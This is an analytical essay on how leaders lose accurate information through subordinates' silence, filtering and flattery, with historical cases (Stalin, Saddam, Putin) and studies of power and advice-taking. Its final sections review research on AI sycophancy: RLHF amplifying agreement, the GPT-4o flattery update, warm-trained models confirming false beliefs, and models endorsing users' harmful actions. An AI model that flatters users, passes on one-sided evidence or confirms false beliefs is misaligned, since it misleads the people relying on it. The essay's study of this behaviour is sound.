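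The 85% can't be taken as an estimate for all workers, because the employees were part-time business students at one university who volunteered after hearing what the study was about, and one incident was enough to be counted in it. But earlier research that Milliken and colleagues review also found that subordinates play down bad news when they report to superiors. They appear to do it most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, though the evidence on this is inconsistent. If that pattern holds, ambitious deputies, who are often the people a leader relies on, filter bad news the most.

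Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They interviewed employees of a large corporation, who had held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used a survey to test whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs and found that these beliefs helped explain why people stay silent, even after accounting for other known influences.

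One of these beliefs is that a boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, because the boss probably created it. The others are that people should not speak up without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up will harm their careers. The belief about data may be the most harmful to a leader who wants early warning, because people usually doubt a plan before they can prove anything.

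These beliefs can keep people silent even when they feel no conscious fear. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An official who feels this way may sincerely deny being afraid of the leader.

### A tolerant leader can still hear nothing

If nobody has openly disagreed with a leader, the staff have never seen how that leader treats people who do. They may have reason to keep quiet even if the leader has never punished dissent, and the leader may not realize this.

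Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new minister punishes critics. A punitive minister would punish four critics out of five, and a tolerant one would punish none. If the official sees someone criticise the minister and go unpunished, that estimate should fall to about 8%. After three such cases, it should be about 0.3%. But a year in which nobody criticises the minister provides no evidence, so the estimate stays at 30% and the official stays quiet for another year. A tolerant minister then continues to be seen as possibly punitive, because officials are too afraid to offer the criticism that would let the minister show otherwise.

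Employees also bring fears from earlier experience, which *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes as beliefs internalised from dealing with authority over time. They may therefore stay silent with a new leader because of an earlier boss, or even a parent or teacher. Of the 34 employees in Milliken and colleagues' interviews who had kept silent, 26 said that others knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to a colleague, and such stories can persist after the manager involved has left.

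But a leader can weaken these beliefs. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. Employees who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, a summary of the same work, adds that this effect was significantly smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. The minister's quickest way to appear open would be to ask for criticism in front of others and then visibly reward the first person who offers it.

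### What five layers do to a warning

In a large organisation, a warning usually has to get past several people before it reaches the leader. If there are five layers and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Each person in this chain passes on four warnings out of five, so nobody is especially timid, but two thirds of the warnings never reach the top. For four out of five to get there, each person would have to pass on about 96%.

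People can also weaken a warning without stopping it. Suppose a field officer puts the chance of failure at 50%, and each of five superiors lowers the figure by a fifth to sound less alarmist. Each change looks like a matter of tone, but the leader ends up reading a figure of about 16%.

These losses also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 50% chance of being in trouble, and assume that staff at the bottom always raise a warning about a troubled project and never about a healthy one. With one layer between them and the leader, hearing nothing should lower the leader's estimate to 17%. With five layers, it should lower the estimate only to 40%. Treating silence as good news is therefore a much bigger mistake at the top of a ministry than at the head of a small team.

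The arithmetic assumes that each layer decides independently. In practice, people in one organisation often share the same fears, so some subjects may never get past the first layer while others reach the top easily. This is most dangerous when the blocked subject is the leader's favourite project.

### Stalin before June 1941

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 surprised much of the Red Army, although Soviet intelligence had been reporting German preparations for months. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had warned of an attack, and so had sources in Berlin.

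Many of these warnings reached Stalin. In the week before the invasion, the head of state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent him a report from a source in the headquarters of the German air force. The source said preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report, calling the source a disinformer.

Fear may have affected how Stalin's subordinates interpreted the intelligence they sent him. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, gave Stalin a summary that included an invasion plan close to the real one, with three German army groups advancing on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But he concluded that rumours of a war that spring were probably British or German disinformation, which was what Stalin believed. The secret police had shot two of Golikov's predecessors, Yan Berzin and Semyon Uritsky, in 1938. Golikov had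 an obvious motive to agree with Stalin, but he may also have believed what he wrote.

This case best supports the rival explanation, that the ruler was told and refused to believe it. Stalin also had reasons for doubt. Britain would have gained from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, some of the dates in earlier warnings had passed without an attack, and the Germans were spreading false explanations for their troop movements. A frank assessment from Golikov might have made the warnings harder to dismiss, but Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later recalled that he and the defence commissar had pressed for an alert in mid-June and that Stalin had refused. Better advice might have persuaded Stalin to put his troops on alert and disperse his aircraft days earlier, though it could not have stopped Hitler from attacking.

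### Saddam Hussein before March 2003

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military's Iraqi Perspectives Project spent two years studying the defeated government through captured documents and interviews with its officials. When Brigadier General Anthony Cucolo presented the results, he said information had been so compartmentalised that neither Saddam nor anyone under him clearly understood Iraq's military strength or the threats it faced, according to *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, from the US military's news service, DVIDS. *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a review of the study in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reports that Saddam and his aides watched a great deal of television during the invasion and lied to each other about what was happening.

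Saddam's advisers believed that the key to survival was never to give him bad news, the historian Amatzia Baram said at a Washington Institute event on the captured records. His former foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, recalled, "It didn't pay to be too popular or smart around Saddam." Saddam also took only raw information from his intelligence services and analysed it himself, which often led him to misunderstand American and Iranian policy.

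*Saddam's Delusions*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses an essay in which historians describe how Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice in 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that Saddam step down temporarily, and Saddam had him killed. The other ministers then insisted that Saddam stay. Two decades later, an adviser would not have needed to see anyone else punished to know that he might be killed for being candid.

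In 2003, much of the truth never reached Iraq's leaders, and in some cases nobody had assembled it. But some did reach them. On 2 April, as American forces approached Baghdad, a Republican Guard commander, Raad al-Hamdani, argued that their main attack was coming from the south. By his account, his superiors passed on Saddam's view that this was a deception and ordered him to move troops elsewhere. Such accounts need some caution, because captured officials had good reason to blame their dead or imprisoned leader for the defeat.

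It is unclear whether better advice would have prevented the war. The FBI's records of its interviews with Saddam became public in 2009, and headlines from that year collected by the National Security Archive report that he had bluffed about having weapons of mass destruction because he feared Iran. If so, he would have learned nothing new from an honest report on his own arsenal. An honest assessment of American intentions might have persuaded him that Iran was the lesser danger, but he would still have had to convince a US government that already distrusted him.

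### Putin before February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine differs from the other two cases because Putin himself chose to start the war, so someone with accurate information could in principle have prevented it by persuading him alone.

Greg Miller and Catherine Belton reported in *The Washington Post* in August 2022 that the FSB, the Russian security service responsible for spying on Ukraine, had polls showing that many Ukrainians were prepared to resist an invasion. Even so, it told the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. Much of this account comes from Ukrainian and Western security officials, who had an interest in making the FSB look incompetent.

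Other warnings were public. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, argued in a Russian military newspaper that Ukrainians would fight and that hopes of a quick victory were unfounded. Putin may also have turned down an alternative to war. In September 2022 Reuters, citing people close to the Russian leadership, reported that Dmitry Kozak, the official Putin had cut short at the Security Council meeting, had a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Kozak reportedly told Putin about it as the war began, and Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the story.

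Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, offer a theory of how a rational dictator ends up with poor advice. Whereas viziers in their earlier model might join an enemy, the aide in this one betrays the ruler through his advice. He learns that she is in danger but tells her she is safe, so she takes no precautions and falls.

Let θ be the probability that the aide reads the situation correctly, and q the probability that the ruler is vulnerable. The aide earns w for loyalty, suffers a punishment π if he lies and the ruler survives, and receives R from the new ruler if she falls. After seeing a sign of danger, he lies if

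R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ).

For example, when q is 0.2, w is 1 and π is 4, an aide who is right 60% of the time lies only if the opposition offers more than 14.3. An aide who is right 90% of the time lies for any offer above 3.2, because he is much surer that the ruler will fall and leave nobody to punish him.

Repression makes the problem worse over time. A ruler who executes her opponents faces fewer challenges, but whoever eventually defeats her is more likely to execute her too. Because she has more to lose, she chooses more loyal but less intelligent aides, whose advice leads to more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin argue that this can leave a fully rational dictator in an "informational bubble". In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, an account of the theory for general readers, Egorov says that clinging to power became more important to Putin the longer he stayed in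 office.

Putin's record partly fits Egorov and Sonin's model. They point out that he came to rely on old personal connections over professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. But they also write that before the invasion he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported the war, whereas the ruler in their model always follows the aide's advice. Good advisers might be enough to help a dictator who had chosen bad ones, but they couldn't help one who disregards good advice unless he became willing to listen.

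Putin may also have wanted control over Ukraine enough to accept heavy losses. In *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Sonin (2024) argues that the invasion would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition, and that no single model can explain it. An accurate forecast of a long war might have changed the timing or scale of the attack without changing its aim. Egorov and Sonin list disastrous decisions, including Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, but caution that people can find arguments that made each one look reasonable beforehand.

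### Letting officials check one another

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because historians rarely investigate how a leader got the bad news that led him to cancel a war. The political scientist Tyler Jost compared a much wider range of crises in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). He argues that leaders often miscalculate because the rules for consulting diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers keep useful information from reaching them.

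*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025), a book review, describes the main ways to organize the officials who advise a leader. In an integrated system, officials advise the leader and also discuss their information with one another. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but cannot easily check what the others report. In a fragmented system, the leader largely excludes officials from decisions, so they have little reason to look for relevant facts. Integration could also change what officials fear, because a general who leaves out an awkward fact risks having a diplomat mention it in front of the leader.

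Jost classified the arrangements in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that countries with integrated systems more often achieved their goals in international crises. Mastro thinks Jost's most important statistical finding is that these arrangements predict a state's decisions in crises better than whether it is a democracy.

His case studies show how information got lost. Before India's war with China in 1962, defence advisers feared that the army could not hold new outposts on the disputed border, but Prime Minister Nehru had marginalised them. US war games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Lyndon Johnson, who worried about dissent from officials, relied on informal Tuesday lunches instead of the National Security Council, and escalated the war. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International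 Crises* (Jost, 2023) finds the same pattern in China, including in the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. By then Mao had cut himself off from the officials he had consulted earlier in the decade, and some of his diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as serious as he thought.

The statistical result does not prove that integration causes better decisions, because leaders choose how they take advice. A leader who is curious and willing to be corrected may both set up an integrated system and judge crises well. India offers some evidence that the system itself matters. It later adopted an integrated system, and Jost argues that this helped it limit mistakes in a crisis with Pakistan in 2001–2002. But that crisis came four decades after Nehru's war, and much else had changed.

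Jost also explains why leaders who would benefit from such a system often reject it. Well-informed officials who talk to one another can embarrass a leader in public, and in some countries they can organise a coup. In Pakistan, where civilian governments feared the army, leaders consistently kept the agencies apart. When Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, he had no way to test the military's advice.

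Mastro mainly objects that officials may be as uncertain as the leader, and that a leader may dismiss accurate information because it conflicts with existing beliefs. Integration would probably have helped most in Saddam's Iraq, where different people knew different parts of the truth and nobody could put them together. It would have helped Stalin less, because he received the warning from German air force headquarters and decided that the source was lying.

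## What power and flattery do to the leader's own judgement

Even when a warning reaches the leader intact, it still has to change the leader's mind. Stalin's refusal to believe his own intelligence services was an extreme case, but experiments suggest that ordinary people also become less willing to revise a judgement when they feel powerful. A survey of American chief executives suggests that flattery has a similar effect.

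### How much weight the powerful give to advice

Psychologists often study advice with guessing games. A participant estimates a number, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. The weight the participant gives to the advice is

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a university charges $30,000, hears $40,000 from an adviser and settles on $32,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.2. When the two people are about equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is usually better, because averaging lets some of their errors cancel. Most people give advice much less weight than that.

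Power appears to make people give advice even less weight. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Next they saw another person's estimates, which were actually the right answers, and could change their own. Those who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate than anyone else's. This confidence accounted for part of the difference in weight.

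The effect was modest. Whether people had or lacked power explained about 5% of the variation in how they used the advice, after allowing for other differences between them. Because the advice was always right, anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse.

A further experiment removed that guarantee. It had 126 students estimate tuition fees at seven universities, with advice taken from earlier students' real guesses, good and bad. The group that had recalled having power again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Its final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group. The paper's abstract reports this difference without qualification, but it falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.086, where researchers normally require less than 0.05). Comparing the students' estimates with simple averaging gives firmer evidence. If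 they had always averaged their own guess with the adviser's, the group that recalled having power would have cut its average error by $1,542 and the other group by only $498, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

See and colleagues also asked 208 people about to start business school how much power they had in their jobs, and asked their coworkers how readily these people took advice. The correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. It became significant only when the analysis controlled for gender, length of acquaintance and how good a leader the coworkers thought the person was. The survey also bears on Machiavelli's fear that a ruler who lets everyone speak frankly will lose respect. Coworkers tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders, though they may have rated people they liked highly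 on both.

### Experts as rivals

*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that people who felt powerful failed to listen more to an adviser with a good record. The researchers used a similar writing exercise with 199 students, who guessed the weights of three people in photographs. They described the adviser either as among the top 5% of earlier performers or as average. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice altogether.

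| Participants had recalled | Average adviser | Top adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |

Tost and colleagues think powerful people treat an expert as a challenge to their standing. In their experiment, participants who had recalled having power felt more competitive than the others when the adviser was an expert, but about as competitive when the adviser was average. Those who felt more competitive were also more confident, and the more confident participants used the advice less.

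In another experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power, but half expected to compete with the adviser in a later task and half expected to cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored experts on 38.7% of their judgements, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. Leaders may therefore listen more to an outside expert who makes clear that the expert also benefits when the leader succeeds. This may also help explain why leaders prefer loyal aides to independent specialists who know more.

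People who feel powerless make the opposite mistake. In the first of the four experiments, participants who had recalled lacking power replaced their own estimate with the adviser's 37.8% of the time, although the adviser was another participant. If the same happens at work, subordinates discard useful knowledge in favor of the boss's view, and the boss ignores what they know.

Both papers found, in experiments with jars of coins, that recalling power lowered the weight people gave to advice. The weight fell by 0.09 in See and colleagues' experiment and more than five times as much, from 0.63 to 0.14, in Tost and colleagues'. Different participants and payments for accuracy might explain some of this gap. Fortune (2023) reported that a psychology journal was retracting a different study by Francesca Gino, one of Tost's co-authors, after Data Colada, a blog that checks research data, alleged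 fraud in it. Gino denies any wrongdoing. See and colleagues' smaller figure is still safer to rely on, because she did not work on their study.

Neither team studied anyone with real authority over a country or a company. Recalling power for two minutes is a weak substitute for having held it for a decade, and a president has briefings and staff that a student in a laboratory lacks. See and colleagues suggest that the effect might shrink if people heard advice before forming their own view.

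### Flattered chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied leaders who did hold power. They surveyed the heads of large and mid-sized American companies and analysed 451 of them. They also surveyed 3,135 people in a position to flatter those leaders, mostly outside directors and senior managers at other firms. They asked this second group how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on strategy. The average was 3.64 times, according to Social Science Space. Each chief executive dealt with many such people, so he or she would have received many more of these compliments than that.

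Some of this flattery contained nothing false. One manager recalled congratulating a chief executive on leading his company through a difficult period. The manager didn't mention that conditions in the industry had been improving and might have been the main reason for the recovery.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence as each chief executive's rating of his or her own strategic judgement and leadership, minus the average rating that the potential flatterers gave in the survey. Chief executives with high social standing, measured by such things as board seats and elite degrees, received more flattery and agreement, and those who received more were more overconfident. When their companies did worse than competitors, overconfident chief executives changed strategy less over the next two years, based on measures such as advertising and research spending, debt levels and the range of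 markets they sold to.

The flattered leaders' companies then tended to keep doing badly, and some of the leaders lost their jobs. Boyer (2012), in *Warning to CEOs*, a press release from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, reports that leaders were up to 64% more likely to be dismissed when heavy flattery coincided with a long period of poor results.

A survey can't prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, because vain leaders may both invite praise and cling to their strategies. Park and colleagues tried to address this by controlling for earlier flattery and, in further analyses, for the leader's earlier overconfidence and a separate measure of narcissism. These checks make vanity a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. The main analysis also left out leaders who departed within three years of the survey, including any whose boards removed them quickly, although they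 scored similarly to the other leaders on the survey measures.

### Why a leader can't simply discount the flattery

A leader who knows that some advisers flatter could take their praise less seriously. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being good. Honest advisers endorse 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Half of all advisers are honest, the other half endorse everything, and the leader can't tell them apart. The chance of hearing "yes" is then

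0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the plan is good, and

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it is bad.

The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the answer raises the chance that the plan is good only to 60%. A "yes" from an adviser known to be honest would have had a ratio of 4 and raised the chance to 80%.

A "no" can come only from an honest adviser. Its probability is 0.1 if the plan is good and 0.4 if it is bad, so it lowers the chance that the plan is good to 20%, the same as if every adviser were honest. Having many flatterers therefore removes most of the value of agreement without reducing the value of dissent.

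Discounting stops the leader from believing too much, but it can't recover what the flatterers would have said if they had been honest. The last column of the table shows how often a leader makes the right choice by going ahead after a "yes" and stopping after a "no", compared with half the time for a coin toss.

| Advisers who endorse everything | Chance the plan is good after "yes" | After "no" | Right decisions |
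|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Half | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Nine in ten | 52% | 20% | 53% |

The leader also hears "no" less often as more advisers flatter. The proportion of "no" answers falls from 50% when every adviser is honest to 25% when half of them flatter and 5% when nine in ten do.

This assumes that dissenters have no motive of their own. A rival may oppose the plan to damage whoever proposed it, and some people object in order to look independent. If half the advisers are honest, 30% endorse everything and 20% reject everything, a "no" lowers the chance that the plan is good only to 33%. A leader therefore has reason to ask what a critic stands to gain, but can also use that question as an excuse to ignore criticism.

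The calculation also assumes that the leader knows how common flatterers are. A leader who thinks they make up a tenth of the advisers, when they really make up half, will think a "yes" raises the chance to 75% when it raises it only to 60%. Most leaders probably guess too low. Park and colleagues review research showing that people readily recognise flattery aimed at others but are less likely to notice it when it is aimed at them. When a compliment suits them, they search their memories for past successes that confirm it. When several people pay the same compliment, they question it less and overestimate how many others share the opinion. Skilled flatterers also disguise their flattery, for example by presenting it as a request for advice. Even a compliment the recipient suspects is insincere can have some influence.

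Asking more people helps only if they decide separately whether to be honest. Suppose five advisers each have the same fifty-fifty chance of being honest or flattering, independently of the others. If all five say "yes", the chance that the plan is good rises to 88%. But fear and ambition often affect everyone in a room at once. If it is equally likely that all five are honest or that all five are flattering, a unanimous "yes" raises the chance only to 57%, less than the 60% from a single adviser. Four "yes" answers and one "no" would raise it to over 98%, because the dissent shows that these advisers say what they think. The lack of objections from Putin's Security Council was therefore very weak evidence that he was right.

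### When the evidence itself is selected

Advisers usually give a leader reasons as well as a verdict, and checking that each reason is true protects the leader less than it seems to.

In February 2026 Batista and Griffiths published an analysis of what happens when someone receives evidence chosen to fit the hypothesis they already hold. Their reasoner, a Bayesian that revises its beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, becomes increasingly confident in the hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth.

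They tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In the original, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and have to discover it. Many guess that the numbers must rise by two, but the rule is only that they must rise.

A small version of the puzzle, using whole numbers from 1 to 10, shows why confidence grows. Only 6 sets of three numbers rise by two each time, while 120 sets simply rise. Suppose a player thinks the two rules equally likely and sees the example 3, 5, 7. If examples are drawn at random from the sets that fit the true rule, this one is 20 times more likely under the narrow rule (one in 6) than under the broad one (one in 120). The player should then be 95% sure of the narrow rule, and a second such example should raise that to 99.8%. But a helper who wants to please will choose examples that rise by two whichever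 rule is true. The player learns nothing about the rule from these examples and should stay at 50%. A random example from the broad rule would have disproved the narrow rule 95% of the time.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people work on their version of the puzzle with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. An ordinary language model hindered discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. When the examples came at random from the true rule, people discovered it five times as often. A number puzzle is far simpler than a decision about war or investment, and nobody's pride depends on it. A leader with a favourite plan might dismiss an unwelcome example more readily than the participants did.

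Kartik Chandra and colleagues studied the same danger over a whole conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). To explain delusional spiralling, in which a chatbot's user becomes more and more convinced of something false, they simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who, like Batista and Griffiths's reasoner, is an ideal Bayesian. Real users are more gullible in some ways, since they can be vain or tired or want something to be true. The simulated user had none of these weaknesses and was still at risk, so being clever and level-headed is not enough protection.

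Chatbots often please users by making up supporting evidence. Chandra and colleagues found that making them stick to facts reduced the spiralling but did not end it. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being good, and there are ten reports on it. Five are favourable, and each of these is twice as likely to appear if the plan is good as if it is bad. The other five are equally strong evidence against it. A leader who reads all ten should stay at 50%. If an adviser passes on only the five favourable reports, and the leader takes them for a fair sample, the leader's estimate will rise to 97% even though the adviser has said nothing false. Ten invented favourable reports would raise it to 99.9%, so a rule against lying makes little difference here.

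A leader who knew that ten reports existed could notice that five were missing and guess what was in them. So it is worth asking a human adviser how many reports there were and who chose which ones to pass on. This check is harder with a language model, because it draws on so much text that it can find true points in favour of almost any plan, and nobody can count the points it left out.

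## How AI models come to flatter, and what that does to decisions

Training on human feedback can teach a language model to flatter without anyone intending it. It is less clear whether this flattery makes people's decisions worse, and the results of two large experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict.

### From a rater's preference to a model's habit

The preference model, which predicts what raters will choose, gives every answer a score r:

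P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer also sets a penalty, β, for drifting too far from how the language model answered before. If training reaches its optimum, the odds that the model gives answer A instead of answer B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

A hypothetical example shows how training can amplify a slight preference. Suppose raters who can't check a fact choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time and the correct answer 45% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores 0.2 higher. If the model at first agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of such cases and β is 0.1, training raises that figure to 76%. A β of 1 would raise it only to 34%, but the model would also learn much less of what else raters value.

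Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five AI assistants gave sycophantic answers across several kinds of task. In existing data on people's preferences, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and training a language model to score well with a preference model sometimes made it less truthful. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), their definition of sycophancy as giving answers that match the user's beliefs instead of truthful ones has become popular.

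But the tendency to flatter may begin before models are trained on human feedback. Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), gave models questions along with an invented biography of the user. Larger models more often gave the answer such a person would favour, and did so about as much before training on human feedback as after it. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since the internet text that models learn from includes many conversations between like-minded people. On this evidence, feedback training fails to remove the tendency and may strengthen it.

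Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers in the field, and 89% agreed that training on people's preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. These are opinions, and they may not be independent, since many of the researchers have presumably read the same few papers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

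OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's interpretation of its own mistake, and because it introduced the changes together, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

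OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win users' approval, so that approval was hardly independent evidence that the training had gone well. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. Employees who keep quiet until they have solid data are guessing, often correctly, that their bosses would also favour numbers over a vague concern.

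OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

### Training a model to be warm

The tone developers choose for a model can also affect what it tells people. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher further trained five language models to sound warm and empathetic. In the 2025 preprint, the warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. The warm versions were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad, although nobody had trained them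 to agree. A likely explanation is that, in the text models learn from, people seldom correct someone they are comforting.

A model can be warm or tactful without changing its advice, but if a developer trains it only for warmth, it may also learn the agreement that usually comes with warmth. The difference between warmth and agreement matters for measuring sycophancy because many tests score tone.

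### When is a model sycophantic?

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and classified the behaviours by whether a model favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by subtler means such as framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered the easiest case to test, in which a model openly gives up a correct answer for the user's wrong one. Only one covered models that quietly lower their standards or show deference to the user's supposed ability.

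In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94% of the researchers considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer under pressure received the highest rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and language that conveys deference only 0.21. The experts' ratings agreed poorly with one another, with a single-rater reliability of 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

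*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic only if the model has given up its independent judgement, so warmth, politeness and even agreement don't count on their own.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that a test for sycophancy can easily confuse a comment's tone with its verdict. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and picked ones that said the poster was. They then told a language model to rewrite each comment to acknowledge the poster's point of view and soften the wording, but keep the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Four common measures of "social sycophancy", which look for things like validation and positivity, still rated the rewritten comments as much more sycophantic than the originals.

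In another experiment by the same team, 200 people compared original replies with such rewrites. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Replies written by models gained only 0.13 points, perhaps because they were already polite. Nobody measured whether posters actually listened. Still, a leader who rejects every courteous adviser as a flatterer will lose some honest ones, and a developer who trains a model to score low on these measures could make it ruder without making it more independent.

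Praise is harder to dismiss as mere style. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most of the excessive praise models give is for what the user has produced or decided, such as an argument or interpretation. Calling a minister's plan brilliant, unlike calling her clever, is a judgment of the plan. Two experiments suggest that one-sided content does more harm than compliments do. Ye and colleagues report that Steve Rathje and colleagues separated the two in 2025 and found that validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. The other experiment, on economic decisions, is discussed below.

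### Eleven models and 2,405 people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) did the most to make AI sycophancy a public issue. The researchers first compared how 11 models and people answered the same requests for advice. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

That figure is ambiguous. If people affirm 39% of the time, 49% more could mean 58% or 88%. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people answering general questions about personal matters affirmed the asker in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear side, and the 11 models did so in 87.4% on average. The gap is 48 percentage points, which is the figure the *Science* paper gives for these questions, so the headline 49% is almost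 certainly in percentage points too. The models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

But the researchers excluded replies that didn't take a clear side, because human judges couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. These made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones, and including them changes the results. The table gives shares of all replies, calculated from the preprint's counts.

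| Adviser | Clearly affirmed | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Mistral-7B, a small model, openly affirmed users no more often than people did. But all 11 models disapproved less often than people, in 2% to 7% of replies compared with 19%. Much of the gap between models and people therefore consists of objections that a person would have raised and the model did not.

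Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected such posts, and an impartial adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would also have scored above zero, but 51% is still high. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, again counting only replies that took a side.

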